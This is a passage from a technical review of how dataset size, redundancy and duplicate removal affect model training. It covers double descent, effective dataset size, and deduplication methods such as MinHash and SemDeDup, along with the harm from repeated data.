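Without noise, the error in this example would fall steadily to zero at n = d. But in the general formula of Belkin and colleagues, useful features that the model leaves out have exactly the same effect as noise, so a model too simple for its task can show the peak even when the data contains no mistakes.

### The 2019 experiments with deep networks

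Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (*Deep Double Descent*, 2019) found the same behaviour in neural networks. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches nearly zero training error, and expected unusual behaviour when the dataset was about that size. This number depends on training length as well as parameter count, because a longer run can fit more examples.

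More data most clearly harmed transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Nakkiran and his co-authors trained them to translate between German and English for 80,000 updates. At some model sizes, training on 18,000 samples gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000, even though the data had no added noise.

The effect was milder in five-layer image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers gave 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. Over a range of model sizes, doubling or quadrupling the number of images did not improve performance, though it did help much smaller and much larger models.

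In these experiments, a larger dataset lowered the error at most model sizes. It also moved the peak in error towards larger models, because it takes a larger model to fit more examples. At model sizes near the new peak, adding data could therefore leave the error unchanged or increase it.

These results showed that more data can hurt a deep network, but the training differed from most pretraining. The translation datasets were tiny, some image networks made 4,000 passes over their data, and most of the image experiments used no weight decay.

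### Regularization and early stopping

In linear regression, the standard remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. This discourages very large weights, much as weight decay does in a neural network. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that with the best λ, the expected error in the regression above never rises as examples are added. The best λ is d × s divided by the signal strength, or 25 in the worked case, whatever the number of examples. With this λ, their large-d approximation gives errors of about 0.64, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.18 at the four sizes in the table, which are all lower than without the penalty and no longer show a peak.

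The proof covers only independent, normally distributed features with equal variance. The same paper gives a counterexample, using data whose noise varies between examples, in which more examples hurt even with the best penalty. Still, tuned regularization also removed or reduced the peak in the paper's experiments with convolutional networks, so it seems to help well beyond the case the proof covers.

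Early stopping ends training once the held-out loss no longer improves, which keeps the model from fitting the noise. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found no case in which more data hurt when they stopped training at the best moment, though they knew of no reason why such a case could not exist. Pruning the data can have a similar effect. In *Information FOMO* (2022), Pickering and Sapsis removed an error peak by selecting about one example in 20.

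A peak that is gone from the test loss may remain in other measurements. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained image generators of many sizes on up to 8,192 photographs of faces. As model size increased, test loss peaked where training loss neared zero, and with larger datasets the peak occurred at larger model sizes. Early stopping removed the peak from the test loss but not from FID, a standard score for image quality. They suspect it remained in FID because they chose when to stop by loss, and that choosing by FID would have removed it there too.

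### How close pretraining comes to the peak

Scaling studies of language models generally show no double descent. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, suggest that regularization may be the reason. In their view, practical training includes enough regularization, both deliberately and as a side effect of early stopping and the usual optimisation methods, that we should not expect the peak. They conclude that double descent is of little direct concern to people who build real systems. Their argument is about adding parameters rather than examples, and they offer it as a possible explanation without testing it.

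The design of the two best-known scaling studies supports part of this argument, but it also made both studies unlikely to find a peak. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models for less than one epoch, which left little opportunity to memorise anything, and Kaplan and colleagues used early stopping when they repeated small subsets. The studies are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer repeats a small dataset for many epochs without early stopping.

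Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did find the peak in small language models. They first trained GPT-style models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They then trained models on web text from which they had removed duplicates. Test loss rose as the information in the text approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once it exceeded that capacity, starting at roughly 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens. Under the settings they give for the random strings, a million updates of 2,048 sequences each, a model would go through a dataset of that size about 20,000 times.

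We can use Morris and colleagues' capacity estimate to work out roughly how far ordinary pretraining is from the peak. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits. The scaling formula from the first section predicts a loss of about 2.0 for such a model, or 2.9 bits per token, so the training text would hold about 44 trillion bits, 1,500 times the model's capacity. The text would match the model's capacity at about 10 billion tokens, a little over one unique token per parameter. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is well past that point. The capacity estimate comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so it may be inaccurate for much larger ones, but even a large error would leave ordinary pretraining far past the peak.

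With a small dataset, this problem arises only if the model also trains for long enough to fit the data. The risk is greatest when a large model trains for many epochs on scarce data, which is more common in biology or chemistry than in general language modelling. Partial repetition may be an exception. In work that *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) builds on, Hernandez and colleagues saw test loss rise and fall when only a small fraction of the text was repeated. The section on duplicates covers this case.

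Sample-wise double descent can occur without labels, so the lack of labels in pretraining doesn't rule it out. In *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024) used artificial data to train networks that compress an input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. At some model sizes, networks trained on 10,000 examples had a higher loss on clean test examples than those trained on 5,000.

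It took a lot of noise to produce this result. In 70% of the training examples, the noise was about 30 times as strong as the signal (a signal-to-noise ratio of −15 decibels). When Rahimi and colleagues varied the size of the model instead, the peak did not appear with 0–20% noisy examples. They also proved that it does not occur as linear autoencoders grow, provided there are enough examples. Their work is good evidence that the effect can occur without labels, but a developer with reasonably clean data has little reason to expect it.

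### Recognising this cause

If a model gets worse as its dataset grows, a useful first step is to compare training error with test error at each dataset size. In sample-wise double descent, training error is near zero for datasets smaller than the one where test error peaks, and it starts to rise at about that peak. For text, the equivalent of near-zero training error is a training loss far below the held-out loss. By the scaling formula, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 1.8 on new text, so a much lower loss on the training text is a sign of memorisation. If training and held-out loss stay close together, the model is not fitting its data exactly, and the decline has some other cause.

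The peak should also move when the model's size changes. In the regression, doubling the number of features doubles the number of examples at which the peak occurs. Longer training should also move the peak towards more examples, since the model can then fit more of them. Stronger regularization or early stopping should shrink the peak. Another check is to combine the predictions of several separately trained models. In the experiments of Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, this helped most near the peak, as one would expect if much of the error there comes from noise that each model fits differently.

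Two of the declines in the previous section fail these tests. Sagawa and Kojima's chemical model had about 140 unique tokens per parameter even on its smallest dataset, and its pretraining loss kept falling. Sultan and colleagues' molecular models were large enough for their data that memorisation was conceivable, but they showed no overfitting. Nomura's piano-music model is a less obvious case, because its apparent peak disappeared in larger models. But 12,000 chunks of music provided over 90 tokens per parameter, and he used early stopping. A peak that depends on model size therefore identifies this cause only if the training error is also close to zero.

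## How redundancy lowers the information in each new example

Several of the researchers who saw performance peak at an intermediate dataset size suspected that the cause was redundancy, the degree to which an example repeats information already in the rest of the dataset. Large datasets contain a lot of it, since web pages copy and paraphrase one another and protein databases hold many close relatives of the same protein. Redundancy makes each added example less useful, which flattens the data-volume curve, but it doesn't by itself make the curve turn down.

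### Why the next example teaches less

Suppose each example in a dataset expresses one of K equally common meanings, and a model learns a meaning completely from its first example. After n random examples, the chance that the next one brings a new meaning is (1 − 1/K)^n, or about e^(−n/K). With K = 100 million, this chance is 37% after 100 million examples, 14% after 200 million and 0.005% after a billion. This is the simplest case of a model by Hutter that *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain diminishing returns in language models.

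In real data, a few meanings are very common and most are rare. The common ones soon stop being new, but new rare ones keep turning up for a long time, so the chance that the next example adds a new meaning falls more slowly than it would if all meanings were equally common. If the frequencies of meanings follow a power law, the error also falls as a power law in the number of examples.

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, offers a reason why such uneven frequencies might be widespread. He links neighbouring inputs at random, where a link means that the same rule handles both. The linked inputs form clusters, and at a critical density of links the cluster sizes follow a power law. Each cluster is one thing for a model to learn. For complex data, the loss falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, because more and more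 of them land in clusters the model has already learned. Brill tested the theory only on toy data.

### Measuring redundancy

Researchers can't count meanings directly, so they measure redundancy indirectly. Most methods start with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to documents so that similar documents get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A simple measure of redundancy is the average cosine similarity between each document's embedding and its nearest neighbour in the dataset.

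The Vendi score measures diversity across a whole set of documents. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes calculating it by putting all the pairwise similarities in a matrix, scaling the matrix's eigenvalues to add up to 1, and taking the exponential of their entropy. Four unrelated documents score 4, while two unrelated pairs of identical documents score 2. With plain cosine similarity, the score cannot exceed the number of embedding dimensions, usually a few hundred or a few thousand, so it suits small selections better than a pretraining corpus. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) cautions that the score counts geometrically distinct embeddings, which may not correspond to distinct content.

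*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) classifies nearest-neighbour measures as local and the Vendi score as global. A corpus that covers every topic evenly but contains one close copy of each document scores poorly on nearest-neighbour measures but well on the Vendi score.

In *Sub-Scaling Laws*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure a dataset's density by grouping the embeddings into clusters and dividing the number of documents by the volume the dataset occupies. They adjust this volume downward when the clusters are tightly packed. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection, has a density of 0.64. Removing duplicates lowers it to 0.56, and selecting documents for low density lowers it to 0.47. Deleting documents at random would also lower density, because fewer documents would be divided by the volume, so density should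 only be compared between samples of the same size.

File compression can measure redundancy without embeddings. The program gzip shortens text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies, so text that shrinks a lot is repetitive. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, trained models on artificial languages of varying complexity. The harder the data was to compress, the more of the compute budget should go to training on more data instead of adding parameters, as one would expect if extra tokens of repetitive text help less. But gzip doesn't detect the redundancy in translations and paraphrases, and random characters compress badly even though a model learns nothing useful from them.

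### Semantic duplicates in stronger models

All these measures give the same result regardless of which model trains on the data. But a French translation of an English page probably adds less for a model that already handles both languages well. Kazdan and colleagues therefore measured redundancy with gradients. A document's gradient describes how training on it would adjust the model's parameters. If two documents have the same gradient, the second only repeats the adjustment from the first.

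Kazdan and colleagues made six altered copies of each of 1,000 English web documents. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. The other three stayed in English, with 5% of the characters swapped, 5% of the words dropped, or every other letter capitalised. For a range of models, they compared each document's gradient with those of its altered copies and those of unrelated English documents.

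In weaker models, several kinds of altered copy had gradients no more similar to the original document's than an unrelated document's gradient was, and sometimes less similar. Surface features such as language and capital letters had the largest effect on gradient similarity in these models. In stronger models, the altered copies' gradients were consistently more similar to the original's than the unrelated document's was. The same change happened within a training run, and larger models reached it in fewer updates.

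This is good evidence that meaning shapes the gradient more in stronger models, and that semantic duplicates (documents with the same meaning but different wording) therefore become more redundant. It is weaker evidence that a translation is close to an exact copy, because one of the main statistics is how often an altered copy is closer to the original than an unrelated document is. That figure could reach 100% even if all the similarities were low.

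Stronger models also tend to train on more text, and larger corpora may contain more semantic duplicates. To test this, Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, drew random samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents, and found each document's nearest neighbour within its sample.

Nearest neighbours get closer in a larger sample even without duplicates, because more points share the same space. If n points spread evenly in d dimensions, the expected number within a small distance x of any point is proportional to n × x^d, so the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as n^(−1/d). The gap between 1 and the cosine similarity of nearest neighbours is proportional to the square of that distance, so it shrinks as n^(−2/d). The measured gap followed a power law of this kind up to about a million documents, but shrank much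 faster above 10 million. In a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, the faster shrinking began at samples about ten times smaller.

The sampling method could explain part of this difference. If a document has one near-copy in the full corpus, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including that copy, and a 50% sample has a 50% chance. Near-copies therefore appear mainly as the sample approaches the size of the corpus, however large the corpus is. The synthetic corpus is about a quarter the size of the web corpus, which alone could move the break to samples a quarter the size. The rest of the difference suggests that the synthetic text is less varied. The embedding model might also contribute, since different documents look like duplicates if their embeddings are too similar.

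### Effective dataset size

The effective dataset size is the number of independent examples from which a model would learn as much as it does from the redundant dataset. Kazdan and colleagues derive it by splitting a document's gradient into three parts: one common to all documents, one shared by documents with the same meaning, and one specific to the wording. Once the common part is subtracted, r is the share of the remaining gradient's average squared length that comes from meaning. It roughly equals the average similarity between the remaining gradients of two documents with the same meaning, and exact copies have a similarity of 1. K is again the number of distinct, equally common meanings.

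Training averages the gradients of many documents. The more independent the documents are, the more their peculiarities cancel, and the shorter the average becomes. Suppose each gradient, without the common part, has an average squared length of v. To find the squared length of the average of n gradients, add up the products of every gradient with every other and with itself, then divide by n². The n products of a gradient with itself contribute v each. There are n(n − 1) products of different documents. Each pair shares a meaning with probability 1/K and then contributes rv, while the other pairs contribute nothing on average. The result is

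squared length of the average = (v/n) × (1 + r(n − 1)/K)

For m independent documents it would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective size = n / (1 + r(n − 1)/K)

With n = 1 billion documents and K = 100 million meanings, the denominator is 2 at r = 0.1 and 6 at r = 0.5. The table also shows the effect of adding another billion documents with the same meanings.

| r | Effective size of 1 billion documents | Effective size of 2 billion | Limit (K/r) |
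|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 million | 667 million | 1 billion |
| 0.5 | 167 million | 182 million | 200 million |
| 1 (exact copies) | 91 million | 95 million | 100 million |

The second billion documents add 167 million effective documents at r = 0.1 but only 15 million at r = 0.5. If r grows with a model's ability, the same corpus runs out of new content sooner for a stronger model. But the stronger model may also learn more from each meaning, so it won't necessarily perform worse.

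The formula is less reliable when some meanings are much more common than others. In that case, Kazdan and colleagues replace K with 1 divided by the probability that two random documents share a meaning. Suppose 1% of documents are versions of the same legal notice and the rest are spread over 100 million meanings. Two random documents are both versions of the notice with probability 1 in 10,000, so K drops to about 10,000, even though the dataset still covers 100 million meanings. The formula measures how noisy the average gradient is, and a few very common meanings can make that noise a poor guide to how much distinct content the dataset has.

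For a real corpus, K is unknown, but Kazdan and colleagues show how to estimate it from nearest-neighbour similarity. Suppose a sample of 1 million documents has an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.80. A reference sample without duplicates gives 0.75, and known duplicates, such as translations, typically give 0.95. The share of documents with a duplicate in the sample is then about (0.80 − 0.75)/(0.95 − 0.75), or 25%. The expected share in a sample of n documents is 1 − e^(−(n − 1)/K), and setting this to 25% gives a K of about 3.5 million. This estimate depends heavily on the similarity chosen for duplicates, and a single value only roughly represents duplicates as varied as translations and paraphrases.

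### What limited pools did to small and large models

To see how a shortage of distinct documents affects training, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn with replacement from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. They used exact repeats instead of semantic duplicates because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise the semantic ones. For comparison, they trained models of each size on almost entirely fresh text with the same compute.

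Even small pools barely raised the loss of the smallest models, but the penalty grew quickly with model size. A developer who extrapolated from the small models would have underestimated the loss of the large ones. The percentage increase in loss followed a power law in compute and pool size, and roughly doubled when the pool was halved. This formula fitted the losses with an average error of 0.77% using the true pool size and 0.90% using the nearest-neighbour estimate. Applying it requires the loss on fresh text as a baseline, which a developer short of data may have to extrapolate.

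The larger models also trained on each document more times. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and assuming about 1,000 tokens per document, the smallest model trained on each document in the smallest pool about 7 times and the largest about 70 times. Kazdan and colleagues think a growing r contributed too, because a formula based only on the ratio of training length to pool size badly underestimated the loss in the worst case. This seems wrong for their experiment, because exact copies have identical gradients in any model, so r was 1 throughout. A likelier explanation is that larger models memorise repeated text more easily. It is unclear how far the result applies to translations and paraphrases.

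### Slower returns and the slope of the scaling law

Chen and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 20 million to 7 billion parameters to look for what they call sub-scaling, where performance improves more slowly than the usual scaling law predicts. They attribute it to dense data, which contains many similar documents, and to training on too many tokens for the model's size. In their comparisons, performance levelled off sooner on dense datasets than on less dense ones. But selecting documents for low density also changes the mix of topics, so redundancy may not be the only reason.

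Chen and colleagues' corrected scaling law predicts loss better than the usual formula. At 500 billion tokens, its average error was 0.16%, compared with 2.5%. However, the correction depends only on the number of tokens per parameter, not on density, so its accuracy supports their claim about training length but doesn't test their claim about redundancy. They also describe the information in a dense dataset as I₀ × n^(−α), which would shrink as the dataset grows. The expression makes sense only if it describes the information gained from each added example, which falls while the total keeps rising.

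Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, derive the slope of the curve from the data's spectrum, which describes how much the data varies in each of many perpendicular directions. They assume that the variation falls as i^(−β) from the first direction to the i-th. (The paper prints the exponent as −1/β, but the result requires −β.) For regression with a ridge penalty λ, the error has two parts. The penalty suppresses some of the true signal, which adds an error of about λ^(2s), where s is larger if the target depends mostly on the directions with the most variation. The model also fits noise in roughly λ^(−1/β) directions, which adds an error proportional to that number divided by n. Choosing λ to balance the two makes the total error fall as n^(−α), with

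α = 2s / (2s + 1/β)

With s = 0.5, α is 0.55 for β = 1.2 and 0.83 for β = 5, so doubling the data cuts the error by 31% in the first case and 44% in the second. Bi and Calhoun call 1/β redundancy, but a high value means that the data varies noticeably in many directions, each of which the model has to learn, not that the examples repeat one another. Their theory treats overlap between examples separately, as a smaller effective sample size that leaves the slope unchanged. In one of their simulations, the model needed nine times as many examples to reach the same error when successive examples had a correlation of 0.8. If near-copies behave like these correlated examples, removing them will not make the curve steeper. Bi and Calhoun tested the theory only on simulated data.

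Returns can diminish without any repetition. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) attributes the gains from more data to the model learning to use words from further back. If the correlation between words fades with distance as distance^(−c), and the number of examples needed to detect a correlation is proportional to 1/correlation², then using context of length k takes about k^(2c) tokens. If the remaining uncertainty about the next token also falls as k^(−g), the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as D^(−g/(2c)), where D is the number of training tokens. Both c and g are measured from the text, and the prediction matched the learning curves of trained models. A flattening learning curve is therefore weak evidence of redundancy unless one of the direct measures also shows it.

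### Why redundancy alone does not cause a decline

In the effective-size formula, each added document increases the effective size, but by less as the effective size approaches K/r. If the loss depends on effective size as the scaling law describes, the loss can level off as documents are added but never rise, so any drop in performance must have an additional cause.

Adding redundant documents can lower performance when the compute budget is fixed. Suppose a developer has enough compute to process 100 million documents and has exactly that many, each with a different meaning. The developer then adds another 100 million documents that express only 1 million further meanings. A random 100 million from the combined pool contains about 50 million of the original documents, so the run covers about 51 million meanings instead of 100 million. Performance may well fall because redundant documents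 have displaced informative ones. With twice the compute, the developer could process everything and cover 101 million meanings. To test for displacement, one can repeat the comparison with enough compute to process the whole pool and see whether the decline disappears.

Redundancy may also do harm by giving common content too much weight. A small model that trains mostly on variants of the same few documents could fit them well but fit everything else worse. Exact repeats also risk memorisation, and *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* attributes real damage to them, which the next section covers. The penalty fitted by Kazdan and colleagues grows without limit as training on the same pool continues, so their formula can predict that the loss rises with longer training on repeats. Adding distinct documents to the pool still lowers the predicted loss in the same formula.

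The molecular models of Sultan and colleagues often did better when pretrained on a subset of the data. Every run processed its whole dataset, so the added molecules didn't displace any others. The mixture of structures was also matched, so the added molecules probably didn't shift the weight given to each kind of structure. Redundancy could explain why the extra molecules didn't help, but not why they made the results worse.

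### When similar examples are evidence

Some protein modellers argue that similar examples are useful. Many others train on clustered data, in which a family of similar sequences counts as one. *recAMPLIFY* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) defends training on unclustered data with an argument it credits to Fournier and colleagues. The number of related versions of a protein in a database is evidence about which variations evolution tolerates, and clustering at 50% similarity discards this evidence. Clustering also gives more weight to sequences without relatives, which are more likely to be sequencing errors, and leaves fewer examples of some functional classes of protein.

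The results are mixed. Jha and colleagues compare AMPLIFY, which was trained on unclustered sequences, with Meta's ESM-2, which was trained on sequences sampled evenly from clusters. Among the small versions (118 and 149 million parameters), AMPLIFY was better at predicting how often each amino acid occurs at a given position in related proteins. Where the human protein had the most common amino acid, AMPLIFY scored 57 out of 100 and ESM-2 scored 38. ESM-2 did better on the other six measures, including recognising a protein's overall fold (64.5% against 56.6%). The two models also differ in design and length of training, which confounds the comparison, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge.

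The pattern is still plausible. A model needs counts to predict how common each variation is, and near-copies supply them. Recognising a fold may depend more on having seen many different families. In the effective-size formula, the differences between relatives belong to the part of the gradient that meaning does not explain, and for some tasks that is the useful part. A developer who measures redundancy without considering the task could delete the examples that contain those differences.

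## Removing duplicates, and the harm done by those that remain

Developers usually remove duplicates before they prune anything else, because removing a copy should lose almost no information. They start with exact copies, which take the least compute to find, and then look for documents that share most of their wording. Some then look for documents that have the same meaning but different wording. No method finds every duplicate, and those that remain can do more harm than their number would suggest.

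### Exact copies

A program can find identical documents without comparing every pair by running each one through a hash function, which turns any text into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number, so the program keeps one document per number. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes doing this first within each of 104 Common Crawl releases and then across all of them. The second pass removed another 43% of the documents and left 12.7 billion.

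Many copies are only partial, such as a licence notice at the bottom of otherwise different pages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found these partial copies with a suffix array. They joined the whole dataset into one long string and sorted all its endings alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted endings are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Endings that begin with the same words are next to each other in this list, so a single scan finds every repeat. When two documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens, the researchers deleted it from one of the documents.

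### Near copies and MinHash

Changing a single word completely changes a document's hash, so comparing the hashes of whole documents misses pages that differ only in a date or a place name. MinHash, which Broder introduced in 1997, finds most of these pages. It represents each document as a set of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, where n is often five. The similarity s of two documents is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either.

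Calculating s for every pair would take far too long, as 12.7 billion documents form about 80 billion billion pairs. MinHash avoids this by using a hash function to assign a pseudo-random number to every n-gram, then recording the smallest number in each document. Each n-gram in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the pair's smallest number. The two recorded numbers match if both documents contain the n-gram with that smallest number, which happens with probability s.

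One match is weak evidence, so the program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into b buckets of r numbers. It flags a pair if all r numbers match in at least one bucket. A given bucket matches with probability s^r, and all b buckets fail to match with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the probability of detection is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With b = 20 buckets and r = 5 hashes per bucket, two documents that are 80% alike match in any given bucket with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328. They fail to match in all 20 with probability 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the program detects the pair with probability 0.9996. It detects a pair that is 50% alike with probability 0.47.

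More numbers per bucket reduce false alarms, and more buckets reduce misses. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 numbers per document to process trillions of tokens of web text, while Lee and colleagues used 9,000. The formula gives these detection probabilities:

| Setting | 50% alike | 70% alike | 80% alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 buckets of 5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.9996 |
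| 14 buckets of 8 (Penedo and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 450 buckets of 20 (Lee and colleagues) | 0.0004 | 0.30 | 0.995 |

Some pipelines check the flagged pairs before deleting anything. *Olmo 3* calculates their true similarity, and Lee and colleagues required that the two texts also match closely token by token. The pipeline then links the confirmed pairs into groups and keeps one document from each group. If documents A and B both match C, all three go into the same group, even if A and B are less alike.

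Lee and colleagues found many duplicates in datasets whose makers had already tried to remove them. One 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times in C4. Using MinHash, they identified 3.0% of C4's documents as near copies, and they found that 7.2% of its tokens belonged to passages repeated exactly. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original dataset, on a version without the near copies, and on a version without the exact repeats, then had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one epoch of training, 1.9% of the tokens from the model trained on the original dataset belonged to passages of 50 or more tokens copied from the training data. That share fell to 0.19% when the near copies were removed and 0.14% when the exact repeats were removed.

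The effect on prediction was smaller. Perplexity on new web text was similar for all three versions, although removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity on Wikipedia by almost 3 points. The models trained on cleaned data did worse on held-out documents that had near copies in the original training set, because memorisation helps on such documents. These made up 4.6% of C4's validation set. A developer who compares datasets by held-out loss should therefore check whether the held-out text has copies in the training data.

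Later work suggests that MinHash should not be used alone. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that MinHash alone gave worse task scores than removing exact repeated passages, and that adding MinHash to exact removal helped little. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports better results when MinHash was combined with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already processed.

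### Copies in meaning

Translations and paraphrases share few n-grams, so neither method finds them, although the results of Kazdan and colleagues suggest that they act more like exact copies as models get stronger. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, compared embeddings instead. Their method has four steps:

1. A pretrained model computes an embedding for every example.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters, each around its own centre.
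3. Within each cluster, the program calculates the cosine similarity of every pair and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
4. It keeps one example from each group of duplicates.

Comparing examples only within clusters cut the number of comparisons by a factor of about 40,000 for a dataset of 440 million images split into 50,000 clusters. The whole procedure took about 1% as much computing time as training.

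Abbas and colleagues tested the method on captioned web images, which they used to train CLIP models to match images with captions. Removing 37% of the images hardly changed accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Removing 50% lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.7% to 68.3% but raised average accuracy on 24 tasks from 54.1% to 54.6%. Removing 60% lowered ImageNet accuracy to 66.9%. Each of these models made 32 passes through its data, so the one with half the images trained for half as long. When a model trained on that half for three quarters of the original training length, it reached 69.2% on ImageNet, better than the model trained on the full dataset.

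This dataset was unusually redundant, with about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag in one cluster. But the result has held up in at least one other implementation. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) cut a related dataset from 377 million to 199 million images with a negligible drop in performance. The gains on C4 were smaller because its makers had already removed many duplicates. Models trained for several epochs on a pruned version needed 10–15% less compute to match models trained for one epoch on the full dataset.

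*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) extended the method for web text, where it found dense clusters that MinHash had missed, such as shoe advertisements generated from one template. D4 first uses SemDeDup to remove a quarter of the documents. It then clusters the rest again and removes the most typical documents, which are those closest to the cluster centres. The second clustering is needed because groups of duplicates pull cluster centres away from real topics, and results were worse without it.

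A 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens that D4 selected from a pool about four times as large. It needed about 20% fewer updates to reach the same perplexity as a model trained on randomly selected text, and its average accuracy on 16 tasks was 2% higher. Computing the embeddings took about a fifth of the compute saved. In a smaller experiment, two passes over 20 billion tokens selected by D4 gave lower perplexity on text from outside general web crawls than one pass over 40 billion randomly selected tokens (16.10 against 16.27).

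D4's last step discards typical documents whether or not they repeat anything, so removing duplicates accounts for only part of its gains. D4 also worsened perplexity on held-out web pages. These pages resembled the training data most closely, and D4 had removed some of the text similar to them.

Developers still use SemDeDup. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version that removed about 30% of a video dataset and kept the highest-resolution copy of each video. The similarity threshold for treating two items as duplicates should be chosen carefully, because a cosine similarity of 0.9 can mean different things in different embedding models. *IronViT* (2026) uses 0.85 for images, while *CuraWeb* (2026) gives 0.95 as a typical value for text. For text pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1.00, *CuraWeb* replaces the fixed threshold with a weighted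 vote to avoid discarding useful documents that only look like duplicates.

### The damage from repeats that remain

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, were the first to find that leftover duplicates do the most harm when repeated an intermediate number of times. They trained each language model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, 90% of these tokens occurred only once, and the other 10% came from repeating a small subset. For an 800-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 100 million tokens repeated 100 times, which raised the loss almost to that of a 340-million-parameter model. Repeating a larger subset fewer times, or a smaller one more often, did less harm.

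Repeated data harmed models' ability to copy from earlier text more than their general prediction. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring the loss on a paragraph from *Harry Potter* that appeared 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, and the number of repetitions was the most harmful one, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. Their general loss was only as bad as that of models up to 15% smaller. The damage coincided with weaker induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

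Every model in the earlier experiment was trained on the same amount of text, or 125 tokens per parameter for the 800-million-parameter model and far more for the small ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with training lengths closer to current practice. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web pages, using 5 to 80 tokens per parameter, where 20 is usual. (The largest model was trained only at 20.) Repeats again made up 10% of the tokens. They varied the number of repeats up to 20,000 and used a smaller repeated pool when the number was higher, so all runs of the same model size and training length used the same compute.

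Loss peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repeats. That may look small, but loss falls so slowly with compute that making up the difference is expensive. For runs without repeats, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted the curve

L = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317)

Without repeats, the largest model would reach a loss of 2.93. With the most harmful repeats, its loss was about 3.01, which a run without repeats would reach with 67% of the compute. The repeats therefore wasted about a third of the compute, compared with 19% to 26% in the smaller models.

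At 20 tokens per parameter, the 344-million-parameter model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, about 690 million of them from repeated documents. The harm peaked at about 155 repeats, where the repeated documents contained only about 4.5 million distinct tokens, or 0.07% of the distinct text in the run. Training on these documents wasted a third of the compute, while leaving them out altogether would have shortened training by only a tenth.

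The peak moved to fewer repeats as models grew. The 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens. Across all the models, the most harmful number of repeats was roughly

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

A model ten times larger is therefore most vulnerable to about one-ninth as many repeats. If the formula held far outside the range of the experiment, the worst case would be about 7 repeats for a model with 8 billion parameters, and less than one repeat above about 60 billion, which makes no sense. The trend is more believable than these figures. The paper's abstract also overstates the growth of the most harmful pool by describing it as faster than compute. The fitted exponent is 0.93, so the pool grows slightly more slowly than compute, though still faster than the number of training tokens.

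Chudnovsky and colleagues ran each combination of settings only once, but the peak appeared across model sizes and training lengths, so it is unlikely to be noise. The figure of one third is less certain, because it comes from a curve with three constants, fitted to six runs. They kept weight decay at 0.01 throughout. Stronger regularization shrinks the peak in double descent and might reduce this damage too, but they did not test this.

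### Why an intermediate number does the most harm

The two extremes do little harm. If each document in the pool appears once, nothing is repeated. If one short document fills a tenth of the training run, the model soon memorises it and effectively trains on the other nine tenths. Repetition does more harm in between, where the pool is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it takes up much of the model's capacity.

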